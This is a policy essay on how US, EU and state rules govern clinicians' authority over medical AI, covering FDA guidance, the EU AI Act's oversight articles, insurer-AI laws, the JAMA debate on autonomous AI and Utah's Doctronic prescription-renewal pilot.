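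The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) recommends telling clinicians in plain language what a program is for, which information it uses, how its method works and how well it performed in testing. The program should also point out relevant information that is missing for the patient. In the sepsis case, such a display might list the man's pulse, white cells and lactate, and show that there was no record of his medicines. The physician could then see that the software had not taken the water tablets into account.

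Clinicians need time as well as information to review software's advice. The FDA thought that those making urgent decisions were more likely to rely on software without checking it, and its 2022 guidance gave software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a medical device. Under this approach, most sepsis warning software would still be regulated even if it displayed its reasons, because a doctor may not have time to read them.

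Technology companies objected that the guidance was narrower than the statute. In 2023, a coalition that included software developers petitioned the FDA to withdraw the guidance. The agency relaxed some of its positions in a January 2026 revision. For example, it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against a program that gives only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. The agency still seems to treat urgency as a reason to doubt that a doctor can review the advice independently.

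The American rule only gives physicians and nurses better information. It regulates software, so a hospital could buy a program that provides perfect explanations and still discipline staff who disagree with it. The explanations may also be of no use to nurses if the program's designers didn't expect nurses to read them.

California's SB 503, also signed in September 2026, will give hospitals more information about systems that don't have to meet FDA requirements. According to Holland & Knight, developers must document a system's intended uses, foreseeable risks, training data and performance for the institutions that use it. These documents go to the hospital, whereas the June version of AB 2575 would have let doctors and nurses ask for a summary of how a system worked. No such right appears in the summary of the version that Newsom vetoed.

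### Human oversight in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act places duties on both the developers and the users of AI systems. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. She must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to stop it safely.

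Article 14 goes beyond the American rule in two ways. It applies whenever a system is high-risk, so a developer can't avoid it by submitting to another form of review. It also treats the power to reject advice, and the information needed to use that power, as part of the product. Article 26 requires the institutions that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Those conditions cover much of what effective authority requires, but the Act does not explicitly provide for time or protection from punishment.

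In the sepsis case, a European hospital could not properly use a high-risk system that offered no way to reject a warning. If the hospital made the nurse responsible for oversight but required a doctor's permission for every rejection, she could argue that she lacked the authority Article 26 requires. The hospital could avoid this problem by making the doctor responsible instead. Article 14 gives neither of them a claim for unfair discipline, so they would have to rely on national employment law.

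These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include emergency patient triage, and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Diagnostic software that counts as a medical device would normally fall under the later date. Until the duties apply, a clinician in the EU can't use Article 14 to demand a way to override a system.

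### Whose judgment insurers must respect

Insurers' software can overrule the treating physician by refusing to pay for the treatment she has chosen. A 2024 California law, described in BenefitsPRO's *California governor vetoes PBM bill and private equity deal review bill* (2024), bars state-regulated health plans and disability insurers from letting AI decide whether care is medically necessary. A licensed physician or another licensed health professional must make that decision.

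Other states have passed similar laws. Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* reports that Washington's SB 5395 prevents insurers from relying solely on AI to deny, delay or limit care, and allows only a licensed or qualified professional to make the final decision to refuse it. Utah's SB 319 requires professionals to base their decisions on independent medical judgment instead of AI recommendations. According to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*, several states bar health plans from using AI to make clinical decisions without a clinician's involvement.

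Washington's law deliberately restricts only refusals, leaving insurers free to let software approve treatment. That makes sense if a wrongful refusal usually hurts a patient more than an unnecessary approval. It would also make sense to require a minimum level of review, because a signature can satisfy a ban on relying "solely" on AI. If Cigna's doctors really spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, a licensed human still technically made every decision. Utah's requirement of independent judgment would be harder to meet at that speed, but an investigator would need records of how long reviewers took and what they read to check compliance.

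Suppose the man with heart failure starts antibiotics after all, and on his fifth day in hospital the insurer's software predicts that he no longer needs hospital care. Under California's law, a licensed professional working for the insurer must consider his case before the insurer refuses to pay for another day. The law protects this reviewer's judgment from the software, but it does not give the treating physician the final say over payment, because the reviewer can still disagree with her. It also would not usually help patients whose insurance falls mainly under federal rules, including members of the Medicare Advantage plans in the dispute over nH Predict.

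## The case for letting AI act without a doctor's final say

In August 2026, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a viewpoint in the American Medical Association's journal JAMA, argued that AI working alone is likely to outperform doctors at cognitive tasks, even when the doctors use AI. Laws that protect a clinician's judgment are based on the assumption that patients do better when somebody can reject the software's advice. If the viewpoint is right, giving doctors the final say will sometimes harm patients.

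Two of the four authors could profit from the change they predict. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an online primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The other two, Ezekiel Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler, work at the University of Pennsylvania. Vinay Prasad, an oncologist who thinks the prediction could come true, says that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. He wants someone without a conflict of interest to write a rebuttal to each essay. The Khoslas' financial interests are a good reason to check the evidence closely, but they do not make the argument wrong.

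The viewpoint covers five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. It predicts that AI will be ready to do such work alone in "some, maybe many" settings by 2030. It leaves out surgery and other physical procedures, and makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors, as epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports. The argument has four premises: AI is more accurate than doctors, doctors' corrections do more harm than good, doctors' skills will decline as they use AI, and AI's test results will hold for real patients.

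### Is AI more accurate?

*AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (epocrates and Physicians Practice, 2026) cites several direct comparisons. The table gives three of them as reported there.

| | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate treatment in 159 simulated consultations (Google's AMIE) | 90% | 37% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first in complex written cases (OpenAI's o3) | 60% of 377 cases | 15.9% of a subset |
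| Optimal recommendation for 461 real patients (Cedars-Sinai's system) | 77.1% | 67.1% |

The gap is smallest for the real patients. Some of the other comparisons also put doctors at a disadvantage. In one cited study of 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system made the correct diagnosis about four times as often as doctors did, but the doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

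Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* gives more detail on what appears to be the Cedars-Sinai study. The AI and the physician made different recommendations in 199 cases, and in 111 of these at least one recommendation was inadequate or potentially harmful. The worse recommendation came from the physician in 71 cases and from the AI in 40. The AI's recommendations were therefore better on average, but a doctor who recognised those 40 cases would still have helped the patients.

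The best evidence on diagnosis now favours AI. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 consistently outperformed physicians, including on real emergency department cases. Newer models have replaced o1, so the gap may have grown. However, *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes that such comparisons mostly use written cases and do not establish that AI is safe or effective in real care.

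### Do doctors make its decisions worse?

The argument that doctors can do harm rests mainly on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results when the people were more accurate than the AI, but made results worse than the AI's own when the AI was more accurate. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies similarly found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone. In the trials of dermatologists and of GPT-4 described earlier, doctors with AI also did worse than the AI alone.

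Emanuel argues that the problem grows as AI improves. In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), he imagined a system that is right 99.9% of the time, which would make ten errors in 10,000 decisions. If a doctor overruled it 100 times and caught all ten errors, she would still replace 90 right decisions with wrong ones.

No system in these comparisons came close to 99.9%. At 77%, a doctor has many more errors to catch. The meta-analysis also averages over many ways of combining people and machines, so it is good evidence that people often overrule AI badly, but not that this is unavoidable. It partly attributes the problem to "algorithm aversion", a tendency to distrust algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate. This tendency is strongest among experts. A hospital could address it without removing the doctor, for example by asking her to name a new fact before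 she overrules the software.

The experiments may also leave out the doctor's most useful work. A reader commenting on Prasad's essay points out that test cases are complete and accurate because an expert has assembled and checked them. A doctor then has little to correct. Real records contain mistakes, and the commenter had seen one that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening. In the sepsis case, the physician contributed mainly by finding out about the water tablets, which a written test case would have mentioned.

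### Are doctors losing their skills?

The premise that using AI erodes doctors' skill has the weakest support. The Polish colonoscopy study is cited as evidence, but the later Japanese and Norwegian studies found no clear decline. Even if the premise is true, letting AI act alone would probably erode skill faster, since doctors who no longer make a type of decision get no practice at it. Emanuel accepts that hospitals would still need doctors who can work without AI during a power cut or a cyberattack.

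### Will the results hold for real patients?

Most of the viewpoint's evidence comes from simulations, so its argument depends most on its premise about real patients. One exception is a 2023 trial in which people with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose doctors adjusted it. But adjusting insulin towards a target blood sugar is a much narrower task than working out why a 74-year-old is short of breath.

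Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, objects that improving measurable steps of care often fails to make patients healthier. His example is the Kenyan trial in which AI improved clinicians' treatment plans without significantly reducing treatment failure. That trial tested clinicians who had AI advice, so it doesn't show how AI would do alone, but it does show that better plans don't always lead to better results. The cardiologist Eric Topol said the claim that AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven" because the studies were not based on real-world medicine.

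Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing in real clinics, and says the lack of regulatory, liability and payment rules is holding it back. Regulators want evidence before they let AI act alone, but some of that evidence can only come from letting it do so. One way to get that evidence, which Utah is now trying, is to start with a task where mistakes are usually minor and reduce the doctor's role in stages.

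### The American Medical Association's reply

The association's chief executive, John Whyte, responded to the viewpoint in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). He doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He also said that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine, which he called "an art".

This does not answer the claim about accuracy. A patient with chest pain might well prefer a language model if it were less likely to miss a heart attack. Even if medicine is more than a set of tasks, somebody still has to decide who should perform each task. The association accepts this in the framework it published that week with the Digital Medicine Society. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* quotes the framework as aiming "not to preserve every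 task physicians perform today".

The framework offers a better reply than Whyte's. Under it, physicians are responsible for balancing competing risks and making decisions that fit each patient's goals. Accuracy alone cannot settle such choices, as the example of the patient with a clot and a history of bleeding showed. But an AI system could ask a patient which outcome he fears more, so this is a clearer argument for letting the patient decide than for letting a doctor decide. Doctors, like the Khoslas, have an interest in who gets the final say, and 99% of those surveyed by Sermo, a network for physicians, wanted to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

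### How Utah's prescription pilot works

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot that lets a chatbot handle prescription renewals, a job the law normally reserves for licensed professionals. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can test a new use of AI. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's software to authorise renewals for a 12-month period, which can be extended once.

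A patient first confirms his identity on Doctronic's website. The chatbot asks about his medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It also has to screen for side effects, allergies and drug interactions. If it finds no problem, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes him to one of Doctronic's doctors. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. About 190 drugs are eligible for renewal, including psychiatric drugs and contraceptives but no injections.

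The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases over which the doctor's role shrinks.

| | What a doctor reviews | When |
|---|---|---|
| Phase one | Every renewal | Before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Phase two | Renewals the software has issued | Soon afterwards |
| Phase three | A random sample | Afterwards |

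The company must show consistent safety in each phase before it moves to the next. The state's description could mean that doctors will check every renewal in phase two, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10%.

Even in phase one, the patient's own doctor does not have the final say, because the doctor who approves the renewal works for Doctronic. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* reports that Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told the state's medical licensing board that individual physicians could not opt out because the choice belonged to the patient. A cardiologist who wants to see a patient before renewing his tablets might therefore find that the patient already has another 90 days' supply.

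### What the pilot has found

In May, the state published results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, about the rest. They thought 31% of the referrals were overly cautious.

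A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. If that figure refers to the recommended renewals, then in about two of every 100 requests the software recommended a renewal that neither doctor would have approved based on the information it had gathered. Accepting a renewal when only one doctor approves is a lenient standard, because the doctor who objected may have been right. All of these doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

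Agreement with doctors also shows only how closely the software matches them. It cannot show that the software is better, which the JAMA authors would expect it to be, or that patients benefit. An early update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported no robust evidence of benefit, because the office planned to measure most benefits in later phases.

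### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh assessment, because a patient's dose may need adjusting or the drug may have stopped working. They also argued that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years.

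The state refused the next day. Its officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. They also argued that the pilot was already operating safely because a licensed physician reviewed every decision. That was a reasonable answer for phase one, but it doesn't support phases two and three, when doctors will no longer review every decision in advance. The American College of Physicians objected to those phases in a letter to the board's chair, opposing independent renewals by AI "without contemporaneous physician review and accountability".

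The pilot was still in phase one seven months after its launch, according to Fierce Healthcare, and the state had set up a joint working group with the board. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reported in October that Utah had added three pilots, for first prescriptions of acne treatments, further prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. The state also announced outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). A first prescription is a bigger step than a renewal, because no doctor has previously judged that the drug suits the patient. In California, AB 1979 will bar hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices from letting AI prescribe independently.

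### Reviewing a decision after it takes effect

Suppose the man with heart failure has gone home and asks the chatbot to renew a drug that can raise potassium to dangerous levels. His kidneys have got worse since his last blood test, but he doesn't know it. In phase one, a doctor notices that the test is four months old and holds the renewal until he has another. In phase two, she notices this two days later, after he has taken two tablets. She can still prevent most of the harm if he answers the phone and she tells him to stop. In phase three, she will probably never see his case.

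A doctor who reviews an AI's decision only afterwards can correct it but not prevent it. How much that matters depends on how soon the doctor reviews it and whether any harm can be undone. Two days on an unnecessary statin would rarely hurt a patient, but two days on a drug that interacts badly with another might.

Random sampling protects few individual patients. If 3% of renewals are mistakes, 1,000 renewals contain 30 mistakes, and a doctor who checks 100 of the renewals will find about three. The company could still use those three to correct the software and protect later patients. The doctor then has authority over the system rather than over any patient's treatment, and she can use it only if the company or the state will act on what she finds.

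Small samples can also miss rare but serious errors. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a launch plan in which doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the software acted alone. If they found no serious errors, the true rate could still be 1.2%, since a system with that rate has about a 5% chance of making none in 250 renewals (0.988²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05).

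Under the agreement, a doctor does not always have to answer for a decision she did not make. The state will not discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the "named prescriber" on a renewal that the software authorised, if she had no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI system. But according to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford University found the contract unclear about the company's accountability if prescribing errors injure patients. A patient who reads a doctor's name on the label may also wrongly assume that she considered his case.

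### From physician oversight to earned authority

The American Medical Association took two different positions on such systems in 2026. Tanya Albert Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that its delegates voted in June to seek laws requiring autonomous and semi-autonomous tools to be part of a physician-led team and "used at the direction of the treating physician". The tools would also need auditable evidence of safety and effectiveness, but the treating physician would remain in charge however good that evidence was.

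The central principle of the association's October framework, quoted by Kallur, is instead that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Under the framework, clinicians should identify what the AI does, test how well it does it and what happens if it fails, and then set what it may do and who oversees it. They should revise these limits as the evidence changes. The oversight may be "human or institutional", so a hospital could monitor a system without having a doctor approve each decision.

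The two positions are compatible if the treating physician chooses to delegate. She could have the software renew her patients' statins and, if it did well, check fewer of its decisions over time. The positions conflict over a service like Doctronic's, which patients use without asking their doctors. Such a service would fail the June requirement even if it never made a mistake, but it might satisfy the October framework once it had a good enough record. Doctronic describes its plans in much the same terms as the framework, promising in *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk* to "earn the right to operate fully autonomously by proving that we should".

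The October framework is not binding, and Kallur's summary of it mentions no performance threshold. Someone still has to decide whether an AI system should match the average doctor, the best doctor or a doctor using AI, and that choice could determine whether the system ever acts alone.

### Should doctors have to earn authority the same way?

Doctors earn their authority mostly through examinations and supervised training rather than by showing how often their decisions are right. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania wants AI to meet standards like those for doctors, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licences for AI medical services. If evidence of performance is the right test for software, it seems unfair to patients to exempt doctors from it. Emanuel says nobody knows exactly how often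 doctors misdiagnose patients, so people are comparing AI with a barely measured standard.

Applying the test to doctors might show a hospital that one physician is excellent at recognising sepsis but poor at recognising clots, and the hospital could then arrange help for her with clots. She would also have the record she needs to judge when to overrule the software. Freidson's complaint that doctors seldom corrected each other would have less force if they could see each other's results.

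Individual doctors are much harder to measure than software. A physician who judges 40 possible cases of sepsis in a year and gets 32 right has an accuracy of 80%, but with so few cases, her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. An AI system used across many hospitals can make thousands of such decisions in a month. If a hospital gave authority only to those who could prove their accuracy, it would favour software partly because software produces more data. Doctors might also avoid difficult patients to protect their scores.

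A strict test would also make it harder to train doctors. New doctors improve partly by making decisions under supervision and seeing the results. If they had to outperform AI before they could decide anything, they might never get the practice they needed to outperform it. Hospitals would eventually run short of doctors who could take over when the system failed, or judge whether it should keep its authority. A hospital that let AI take over a task would therefore still need some doctors to perform it independently, and would have to accept that some of their patients might get slightly worse care.
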